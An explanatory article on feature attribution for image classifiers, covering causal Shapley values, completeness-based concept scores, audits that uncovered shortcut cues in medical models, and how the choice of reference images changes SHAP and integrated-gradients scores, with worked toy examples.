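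The circles and rectangles show how much depends on that model. Three drawing programs could have produced the same collection. One decides at random whether to draw a circle, then adds a rectangle with a probability of 80% if there is a circle and 20% if not. Another starts with the rectangle and uses the same probabilities for the circle. The last picks one of four templates at random, with the right frequencies, and the template fixes both shapes. For an image with both shapes, the scores are:

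| Drawing program | Circle | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle first | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rectangle first | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Template | 0.40 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP gives 0.40 and 0 for all three programs, and conditional SHAP gives 0.28 and 0.12 for all three. Causal Shapley values differ between programs because v({rectangle}) differs. If the program draws the rectangle first, forcing it to draw one puts a circle in 80% of the images, so the expected output is 0.74. Under the other two programs, forcing a rectangle has no effect on circles, and the expected output stays at 0.50. The analyst can't determine which row to use from any statistical analysis of the images, because the three collections are identical.

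Heskes and colleagues also divide each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. When feature i joins the features in S, let R be the features that are still absent. The change in the value function is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},X_R)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]-v(S)$$

$$\text{indirect}=v(S\cup\{i\})-\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},X_R)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

The direct part of a feature's contribution is the change in output when feature i is set and the absent features stay as they were. The indirect part is the further change when the absent features respond to feature i. Marginal SHAP includes only the direct part. With the rectangle-first program, a rectangle that joins first has a direct effect of 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 and an indirect effect of 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. If it joins second, the circle is already set and both effects are zero. The rectangle's score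 is the average over the two orders, 0.12, and is entirely indirect. The circle contributes 0.40 if it joins first and 0.16 if it joins second, so its score is 0.28, all of it direct.

Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value does not measure the size of an effect. Under the rectangle-first program, the expected output is 0.74 if someone forces a rectangle and 0.26 if someone forbids it. The difference is 0.48, four times the rectangle's score. Two-thirds of the gap between the effect and the score comes from comparing the rectangle with the average image instead of with images that have none. The rest comes from the orders in which the circle is added first, because adding the rectangle then doesn't change the expected output.

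Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so its explanations for the two days were nearly the same. The causal version also attributed part of each prediction to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

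For the bike model, Heskes and colleagues needed only a rough causal order, with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. For groups of features that they could not order, they had to specify whether the correlations came from common causes or from mutual influence. This makes the method much easier to use than one that requires a full graph, though they acknowledge that some effects are not identifiable even with a full graph. Applying the method to image concepts requires a further step, because the bike model receives the season and the temperature as numbers, but an image classifier does not receive "effusion" as an input. The function f in the formula therefore has to be a surrogate for the classifier, and the causal graph cannot correct a surrogate that misrepresents it.

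### Credit for arrows and paths

If the program always draws the rectangle first, an analyst might object to counting the order in which the circle joins first. An asymmetric Shapley value uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives the rectangle 0.24 and the circle 0.16, so the rectangle, which the classifier ignores, scores higher than the circle, which it responds to. Heskes and colleagues think this version may suit events with a clear order in time, but they show that it is fragile. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated features is present. For an image with an output of 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second in the causal graph, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, even though the features and the classifier are the same.

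*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph. The method fixes the value that one arrow carries without intervening on the other arrows from the same cause. It averages each arrow's contribution over the orders that respect the graph. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of the arrows that leave it.

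In their example, X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, and X₂ is X₁ plus another random number between 0 and 1. The output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. They explain why the output is 2 when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, relative to a baseline output of 0. Setting X₁ to 1 raises the expected output to 1.5, because X₂ then averages 1.5, and setting X₂ to 2 raises it to 2. Averaging each feature's contribution over both orders gives X₁ a score of 0.75 and X₂ a score of 1.25, even though half of X₂'s value came from X₁. Their own method gives 1.5 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂.

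The asymmetric Shapley value gives the same 1.5 and 0.5, so this example does not show that arrows are needed. The two methods give different scores when a cause and its effect act on the output together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if both shapes are present, and the program draws the rectangle first. The asymmetric scores are 0.40 for the rectangle and 0.20 for the circle. Scoring the arrows gives about 0.43 and 0.17, because the rectangle can now receive part of the gain from appearing alongside a circle that is already fixed. Sun and colleagues regard sharing that gain as essential to a fair division, but it changes the scores little here.

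They state that their scores are not estimates of causal effects. In their example, a person's body mass index is five units above a baseline, and the person sleeps two hours less than the baseline. If each unit adds an average of 1 percentage point to the predicted risk of a heart attack and each lost hour of sleep adds 2, the two factors together would add 9 points. If the factors reinforce each other, the model's prediction might rise by 11 points, which an attribution could divide into 6.5 for body mass index and 4.5 for sleep. This division accounts for the total, but it does not show how far the risk would fall if the person slept more and changed nothing else.

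In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, published in October 2026, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues follow causal paths instead. They start from integrated gradients, a technique that moves the input from a baseline to its actual value in small steps and adds up how much each feature's movement changes the output. They train a second model to predict each feature from its causes. When a feature moves, they credit the predicted part of the movement to the feature's causes, as an indirect effect, and the rest to the feature itself. The basic version follows indirect effects through only one intermediate feature, but they also give an extension for longer paths.

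The method's main advantage is speed. In a simulation with known effects, it ranked the features that have no causes of their own almost perfectly, slightly better than causal Shapley values did, and in a fraction of the time. Michiels and colleagues also applied it to cell data with up to 6,941 genes, where causal Shapley values were too slow to compute. Removing or reversing arrows in the causal graph made the results worse, but adding arrows did almost no harm. Hidden confounders are a more basic problem, because the method counts their influence as a feature's direct effect.

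Michiels and colleagues did not test it on images. They also say it is not meant for debugging a model's odd behaviour, since a feature that the model ignores can get credit for what it causes. This applies to every method here that includes indirect effects. Giving such credit is correct for a question like the conservationist's, but an engineer who removed rectangles from finished images because of their scores would not change the model's output.

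### Explanations made of pixels

Analysts can avoid most of these assumptions by explaining an output with pixels alone. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, using the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular event. They give every pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked (replaced by a preset value). An explanation is a set of pixels that gives the same class as the whole image when all other pixels are masked, and that contains no smaller set that does so.

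An image can have several explanations. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, imagine a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Chockler and colleagues score a pixel by finding the smallest explanation that contains it. If that explanation has k pixels, the pixel's responsibility is 1/k.

Computing this exactly is intractable, so the tool approximates it. It splits the image into four rectangles, tests which combinations preserve the original class, and splits the important rectangles again. It repeats this from other random starting splits and ranks the pixels by their average responsibility. Finally, it reveals pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original class again. The explanations covered 3–5% of the image on average.

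The definition is this simple only because it assumes that pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them does not change the others. The general definition that Chockler and Halpern use also has a necessity condition, which requires some part of an explanation to belong to an actual cause of the output. They prove that this condition follows from the others if the pixels are independent, include everything that directly affects the output, and can be set to values that change the class.

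Chockler and colleagues argue that the independence assumption is accurate for images because covering part of a classifier's input image does not change the other pixels, however strongly the pixels are correlated. They add that the assumption may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts from the image and then predict the class from those concepts. Masking one pixel still does not change the others in such a model, so the problem is presumably that the concepts may depend on one another.

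Chockler and Halpern were less confident that pixels don't affect one another. They describe two pixels, each with a power switch, where the first pixel turns the second off whenever the first is on. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. With both switches on, only the first pixel lights up, and the usual tools would identify it as the explanation. But if someone switches it off, the second lights up and the image is still "active". Chockler and Halpern thought that real images might contain some causal links between pixels, and noted in 2024 that no existing approach handled them. The disagreement largely disappears once we specify when the intervention happens. Someone can overwrite any pixel in a finished file without affecting another, but in the display or camera that produces the image, one pixel's value may well affect its neighbour's.

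A set of pixels that is sufficient by itself may stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels that a network classified as "ladybug", the same class it gave the whole image. Revealing a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the class to "newt". A sufficient set can also produce the same class with much lower confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image and 0.04 on the sufficient pixels.

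Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for sets of pixels that are necessary as well as sufficient, meaning that masking them changes the class. For the washbasin, such a set raised the confidence to about 0.76, and masking it changed the class to "toilet seat". To reproduce the original confidence of 0.6, they had to show 82% of the image. All these sets describe what the classifier does with pixels, and finding them doesn't require a causal model of washbasins or ladybugs.

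## How can the chosen features miss what drives the prediction?

Analysts usually have to choose features before they know everything the classifier responds to. If they leave out the feature that most affects the prediction, a Shapley calculation still scores every remaining feature, and the scores still sum to the total being attributed.

### Where feature lists come from

Many feature lists come from a dataset's annotations, such as the bird attributes and the findings in radiologists' reports. People wrote these annotations to describe birds and patients, so they rarely recorded the lighting, the camera or the scanner, even though a classifier can learn from all three. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network from 2019 that was trained to detect hip fractures and relied on the type of scanner.

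Other lists come from experts. Dermatologists have a 7-point checklist of structures that suggest melanoma in a magnified image of a mole, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used those seven concepts to audit melanoma classifiers. The checklist describes how doctors recognise melanoma, but a network may do it differently. Rahman and colleagues mention a certified network that gave higher melanoma scores to skin with surgical ink markings, which are not on the checklist. The markings cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

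Some analysts now ask a language model to write the list of concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that people and language models typically create concepts without using the training data or the network, so the concepts can miss how a particular set of images varies. It proposes extracting the concepts from the network with a sparse autoencoder, which can pick up cues that nobody thought to look for.

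Someone still has to name those cues. A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 units, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the samples that activate a unit most and ask what they have in common. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the top images works only for features that occupy a particular part of the image. A colour cast over the whole image would be hard to name this way. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that some learned concepts show no clear visual pattern, possibly because the autoencoder failed to split them into simpler ones. An analyst who discards such units may lose something the classifier relies on.

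In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well the names fit. They cut images into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model read each patch's caption and activation from five images that strongly activated a unit, and proposed a name for the unit. A language model then used the name to predict the unit's activations in ten other images, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The unit's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

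They ran this test on bird photographs and two general photo collections. The score did not correlate with the usual measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activations, and those measures did not correlate with one another. An autoencoder can therefore do well on one measure and still produce a poor feature list. The method also depends on the captions, since a name is unlikely to include a bluish tint if no caption does.

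Analysts often shorten automatically generated feature lists as well. Xie and Al-Moubayed, studying a language model, started with 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features and kept 116 for part of their analysis, partly by dropping any that were active in fewer than 5% of cases. The same filter on an image classifier could remove the feature for a rare but decisive cue, such as ink on the skin. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

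### Why the scores give no warning

In the running example, the classifier responds only to circles. Suppose the annotators recorded only the rectangles. A surrogate fitted to their table predicts 0.74 for images with a rectangle and 0.26 for images without one, because those are the average scores of the two groups. For an image with both shapes, the rectangle's Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{rectangle}}=v(\{\text{rectangle}\})-v(\varnothing)=0.74-0.50=0.24$$

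Marginal SHAP gave the rectangle a score of 0 when the circle was on the list. Dropping the circle raises that score to 0.24, and the analyst cannot tell from the scores that anything is wrong. Shapley's rule guarantees only that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the analyst's list of features. Here N contains only the rectangle, so its score of 0.24 is the entire difference, and the classifier's actual output of 0.90 does not enter the calculation.

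If the two shapes were unrelated, the surrogate would predict 0.50 for every image and the rectangle would score 0. The scores would again sum to v(N) − v(∅), since both values would be 0.50. The credit for an omitted driver therefore either goes to listed features that tend to appear with it or disappears. In the first case, the omitted driver may be a hidden confounder.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

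In their review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) warn that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered. They recommend a test from *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which measures how much of a network's accuracy remains when the listed concepts are the only information it receives about an image.

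Yeh and colleagues split the network at one of its layers. For each patch of an image, they measure how closely the activations at that layer point in each concept's direction, and they set small values to zero. They then train a small extra network, g, to turn these concept scores back into activations, and let the original network's remaining layers predict a class from the result. The completeness of a set of concepts C is

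$$\eta(C)=\frac{\sup_g P[\hat y_g(x)=y]-a}{P[\hat y(x)=y]-a}$$

The true label is y, the network's usual prediction is ŷ(x), its prediction from the concept scores alone is ŷ_g(x), and the accuracy of random guessing is a. The symbol sup means that the formula uses the best possible translation g, which Yeh and colleagues approximated with a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. With ten equally common classes, a = 0.1. If the network is right 90% of the time with the whole image and 70% of the time with the concept scores alone, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

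ConceptSHAP divides this number among the concepts, using the Shapley formula with completeness as the value function, so the scores add up to η(C). An analyst can tell from a total of 0.4 that the concepts miss a lot, because a total of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy. Ordinary SHAP gives no such warning, and its scores are in different units. ConceptSHAP measures a share of accuracy over a collection of images, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that changing the concept would change any image's output by 0.3.

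Omitting a single feature can reduce completeness from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that computes the XOR of m features, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present. Each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the others. Someone who knows all the features can work out the output, so the completeness is 1. Someone who knows all but one can only guess, because the missing feature determines whether the count is odd or even, so the completeness is 0. With ten features, each has a ConceptSHAP score of 0.1 on the full list and 0 on any list of nine. A low completeness score therefore shows that the list is missing something, but not how much.

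Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to discover concepts, by searching for directions in the network that maximize it. Extra terms in the objective favour directions with similar-looking patches and keep the directions distinct. To test the method, they generated images with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. They then asked 20 people to look at the ten patches closest to each discovered concept and pick the shape they had in common. Each person judged two methods, and each method had eight judges. With the new method, people identified all five relevant shapes. With the alternatives, which group or compress activations without regard to completeness, they identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average.

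This case was easier than one with correlated shapes, because Yeh and colleagues generated each shape independently. None of the ten irrelevant shapes could help predict the labels by correlating with a relevant one.

Yeh and colleagues explained a network that classified pictures of 50 kinds of animals, from the Animals with Attributes dataset, with 90% accuracy. They extracted 70 concepts from 26,905 training images and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. One concept matched oval heads with large black eyes, and was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another matched grass, and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The automatic search was useful because it found the grass, which a list of body parts would have omitted. But these animals often appear on grass, so the grass concept would help to predict the right label even if the network made little use of it.

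### Prediction without an effect

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, make it clear what completeness measures. They replace the true label with the classifier's own decision, since someone who asks how an applicant's profession affects a loan decision doesn't need to know whether the loan was repaid. For one yes-or-no concept c and a decision h(x) of +1 or −1, they prove that the best accuracy obtainable from the concept is

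$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}P(c(x)=\ell)\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\bigr|$$

Everything on the right is an average over images as they are. Nothing in it describes what would happen if someone changed the concept.

In the running example, let the decision be "yes" when the score is above 0.5. The average decision is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for images with a rectangle and −0.6 for images without one. The formula gives ½ + ½(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, so the rectangle predicts the classifier's decision 80% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the rectangle's completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, even though it has no effect on the decision. If the two shapes always appeared together, its completeness would be 1.

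Adding the circle to the list does not solve the problem. Completeness is 1 for the circle alone and for both shapes together. ConceptSHAP gives the circle ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7 and the rectangle ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3. These are in the same proportions as the 0.28 and 0.12 from conditional SHAP because both methods credit the rectangle for the information it carries about the circle.

Yeh and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they applied their method to a classifier of film reviews. They added typical phrases from one concept at a time to the end of every test review. Phrases from the first concept, which included direct insults such as "wasting my time", lowered the classifier's average score from 0.52 to 0.10. Phrases from the second, which covered milder complaints, lowered it only to 0.36, although that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score (0.31 against 0.28). They attribute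 the higher score to the second concept's usefulness in identifying weakly negative reviews, which contribute a lot to accuracy. This evidence comes from text, but an image concept could just as easily have a higher ConceptSHAP score than another while changing the output less.

A residual check looks for omissions more directly. The residual is the classifier's score minus the score predicted from the feature list. With only the rectangle on the list, the residuals are:

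| Image | Share of images | Classifier's score | Prediction from rectangle | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shapes | 40% | 0.90 | 0.74 | +0.16 |
| Circle only | 10% | 0.90 | 0.26 | +0.64 |
| Rectangle only | 10% | 0.10 | 0.74 | −0.64 |
| Neither | 40% | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

The rectangle's score of 0.24 looked fine on its own, but the classifier gave that image 0.90 and the list predicts 0.74. An analyst who sorts the images by residual will find lone circles at one end and lone rectangles at the other, and can probably guess which feature is missing from the list.

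Residuals can also reveal omissions that don't lower completeness. Suppose a classifier scores images with a circle 0.9 in bright light and 0.7 in dim light, and scores all other images 0.1. The circle predicts every yes-or-no decision, so a list with only the circle has a completeness of 1. But lighting changes the score of images with circles by 0.2, so if the two kinds of light are equally common, these images have residuals of plus or minus 0.1.

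However, annotation errors can also cause a large residual, as can a surrogate too simple to represent how the features combine, so a large residual doesn't prove that a feature is missing. A feature can also be missing when the residual is zero. If circles and rectangles always appear together, a surrogate that uses only the rectangle predicts every score perfectly and gives the rectangle the full 0.40.

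### Do people notice a shortcut nobody told them about?

Analysts might still notice from the explanations that something is wrong. An early study seemed encouraging, but it gave people the relevant concept instead of making them discover it. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar describe the study, in which Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to decide whether a network was recognising objects or reading captions printed on the pictures. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, about the rate expected from guessing. People almost always got it right with scores from TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method of testing a named concept, but the caption was one of the concepts scored.

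Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with shortcuts planted in the images. In one version, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to a clean image changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

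TCAV detected the tag when it was among the concepts tested. When the tag was left out, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty network's scores for the medical concepts from those of a sound network. TCAV had trouble detecting the blur even when the researchers included it as a concept. Heatmaps also gave false positives, often highlighting the tag in networks that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew which shortcuts to watch for, and the rest did not. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

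| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure for all types of explanation and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may help detect unknown shortcuts.

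TCAV may also be less reliable for listed concepts than these studies suggest. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported testing TCAV on 16 classifiers, each of which they had trained to detect one concept from the dermatologists' checklist. TCAV identified the right concept for 11 of them, but for none of the four that used a vision transformer, a common modern type of network.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 participants tried to learn how a classifier makes decisions. One of the tasks involved wolves and huskies, a standard test of whether people can spot a bias. Participants who received uninformative explanations became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than those who received none. Scores for a list of features that omits the main driver may well have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test this.

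### What audits found off the list

Audits of medical classifiers have uncovered many cues that no checklist would have included. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers of skin lesions, two of them from smartphone apps. The team trained generative models to alter a photograph until the classifier changed its prediction, rather than starting from a list of features. Each photograph produced one version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which was which, described the differences within each pair.

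The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also look for. But the dermatologists also noticed changes in hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole picture. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, notes in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps are not suited to such differences in texture and tone.

To confirm the effect of colour, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 images by computer. Pinker images made one classifier's predictions more benign, by up to 0.17, and another's more malignant. The researchers couldn't test most other cues this way, because no available technique could reliably change one without changing others. The evidence for hair and skin texture therefore rests on the generated images.

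In one of their cases, a smartphone app misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. People who write feature lists tend to think of things an image contains, so they can overlook an absence. Attribution methods may have the same weakness, though the evidence so far comes from a language model. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional phrase to a neutral sentence, attribution scores identified the affected features with an accuracy measure of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted an emotional word instead, the result was 0.52.

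A prediction can also depend on a finding that the analyst listed only for a different prediction. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add single diseases to chest X-rays. In every classifier it tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia, but an analyst explaining the hernia prediction would probably not have listed fluid in the lungs. Some of the change may come from the generator, though, if it also altered parts of the image unrelated to the added disease.

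Another approach is to make the list so long that researchers hardly have to choose what goes on it. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the 20,000 most common English words, along with dermatological terms, on OpenFlamingo, a family of language models that accept images and answer in text. They used a separate model to estimate how well each word fitted each image. They then used those estimates to derive a direction in OpenFlamingo's activations for every word, and measured how a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant".

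Two of the terms that raised this probability were "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae", the medical names for small bleeds under the skin. The images that best matched these terms instead showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The ink was a real cue listed under the wrong names, and the researchers recognised it only by looking at the images. When they drew ink dots on images of plain skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for lighter skin it rose only without the examples. A feature that an analyst can safely omit for one prompt or group of patients may therefore be essential for another.

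Similarly, "neck" and "collar" led researchers to discover that OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of malignancy to lesions on the face and neck. In chest X-rays, "wiring" turned out to mean pacemaker wires and other equipment, which suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

Janizek and colleagues also tested their method on simple drawings for which they could measure the true effects. In some of these tests, they made a feature lower the probability of a label during training but appear together with that label in the test images. Their method got the direction of the effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between images and outputs. But it failed when the feature that mattered was a shape's position (left or right, top or bottom). The words for these positions are common in English, so adding more words to the list would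 not have helped.

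## How do the image background and the choice of reference images change an attribution?

Even when the feature list includes everything that matters, the scores depend on what the analyst puts in place of absent features. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, hiding either the duck or the lake leaves a hole that has to be filled. The word "background" has two meanings here. The image background is the part of the picture around the object, such as the lake, while "background data" is the SHAP software's term for the reference distribution. When the image background is a feature on the list, the reference images determine which scene replaces it.

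### A bird on water

Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "bird":

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| No bird | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An analyst wants to explain the 0.9 for a photograph of a bird on water, and lists two features, the bird and the image background. With a picture of empty land as the reference, the output is 0.1 when both features are absent, 0.6 with only the bird, 0.3 with only the water and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values are

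$$\phi_{\text{bird}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3)=0.55,\qquad \phi_{\text{background}}=\tfrac12(0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.6)=0.25$$

If the analyst uses a picture of empty water instead, hiding the image background replaces water with water and changes nothing. The bird then scores 0.60 and the background 0, although the classifier and the photograph are the same as before. Other references give other scores:

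| Reference | Output for the reference | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Empty water | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bird on land | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half empty land, half empty water | 0.2 (average) | 0.575 | 0.125 |

The last row is the average of the first two. A marginal SHAP score is always the average of the scores from the individual reference images, because the value function is an average over those images and the Shapley formula is linear in that function. If a share q of the empty reference scenes show water, the background's score is 0.25 × (1 − q). An analyst who checks whether the classifier relies on water, but takes 90% of the reference scenes from lakes, will get a score of only 0.025, even though replacing the water with land would still lower the output by 0.3.

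As in the earlier example of the beak and feathers, these scores differ only because the references differ. The score for "bird" compares this bird with an empty scene in the first row and with another bird in the third. A reader who sees only a background score of 0 cannot tell whether the classifier ignores the scene or the reference contained the same scene. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the reference along with the attribution.

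### Swapping the scene behind an object

Researchers can test directly whether a classifier uses the image background by pasting an object onto another scene. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class in one test set, and onto backgrounds from random classes in another.

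A ResNet-50, a common type of network, classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the backgrounds were replaced with others from the same class and 76.3% when they were replaced with random ones. Both altered sets contain flaws from cutting and pasting, so the 6-point gap between them is the better estimate of how much the network relied on the background to identify the class. An analyst who compared only the originals with the random-background images would have attributed the whole 20-point drop to the background. The gap between the two altered sets was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on images from the nine classes.

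Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. In the worst case, when the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, a network answered with the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5% of the objects.

Waterbirds, another early test, became a standard benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. The average stayed high because the rare combinations contribute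 little to it.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 model that matches images with text. Without extra training, it classified 72.4% of Waterbirds images correctly on average and 50.9% in the worst group. They then trained a simple classifier on SigLIP 2's internal representations, using only images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Accuracy in the worst group fell to 21.9%, well below what guessing would achieve.

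They largely removed this dependence by pasting each object onto many random scenes, averaging SigLIP 2's representations of the resulting images, and retraining the model to give every version that average representation. The same simple classifier then reached 92.7% accuracy in the worst group. Training on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels gave 76.8%, so seeing more varied scenes accounts for only part of the improvement. A high attribution to water can therefore be right for one version of a model and wrong for another that gives the same answers on typical images.

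Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects into 260 scenes that matched them to varying degrees, then tested 35 networks, all published by 2023, on the resulting 953,862 images. They measured the mismatch by using the final layers of ten classifiers to compare the pasted object's class with that of the object originally in the scene. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst matches than for the best. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they adjusted for the size and position of the objects and for how hard each object and scene was.

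The direction of the effect varied by scene, and in 76 of the 260 scenes accuracy tended to rise as the mismatch grew. Mismatched objects were mostly harder to recognise in natural scenes, while many of the 76 exceptions were places such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people's surroundings may suit a wider range of objects, but they did not test this.

Removing the scene can also have opposite effects on different models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports this for two models that accept images and answer in text. Masking everything except one object raised LLaVA's accuracy in naming the object from 62% to 71%, while InternVL did better with the scene present. A positive attribution score for the scene in one model is therefore poor evidence about the scene's effect on another.

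### What the reference sets and the path divides

The choice of reference also matters for integrated gradients, which moves the image from a reference to its actual state in small steps. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate two choices in this method: the reference image x₀ and the path γ from it to the actual image x₁. Feature i receives

$$\Phi_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

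The integrand is the output's sensitivity to the feature at time t, multiplied by how fast the feature is changing. The sum of the integrands over all features is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so the scores add up to f(x₁) − f(x₀) whatever the path. Changing the reference can change this total, but changing the path between fixed endpoints can only change how the total is divided among the features.

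The bird example shows both effects. Let b measure how much of the bird is visible and w how much of the scene is water, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The function

$$f(b,w)=0.1+0.5b+0.2w+0.1bw$$

gives the four scores in the first table and fills in the values between them. Different paths to the bird on water then give these attributions:

| Path | Bird | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From empty land, bird and water together | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
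| From empty land, bird first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| From empty land, water first | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| From empty water, adding the bird | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| From empty water, draining it, adding the bird, refilling it | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Starting from empty land, changing the order in which the bird and the water appear shifts 0.1 of credit from one to the other. The path matters only because of the term 0.1bw, the extra output when a bird and water appear together. In the last row, draining the water before the bird arrives lowers the output by 0.2, and refilling it afterwards raises the output by 0.3, so the background gets 0.1 of credit even though it is the same at the start and the end.

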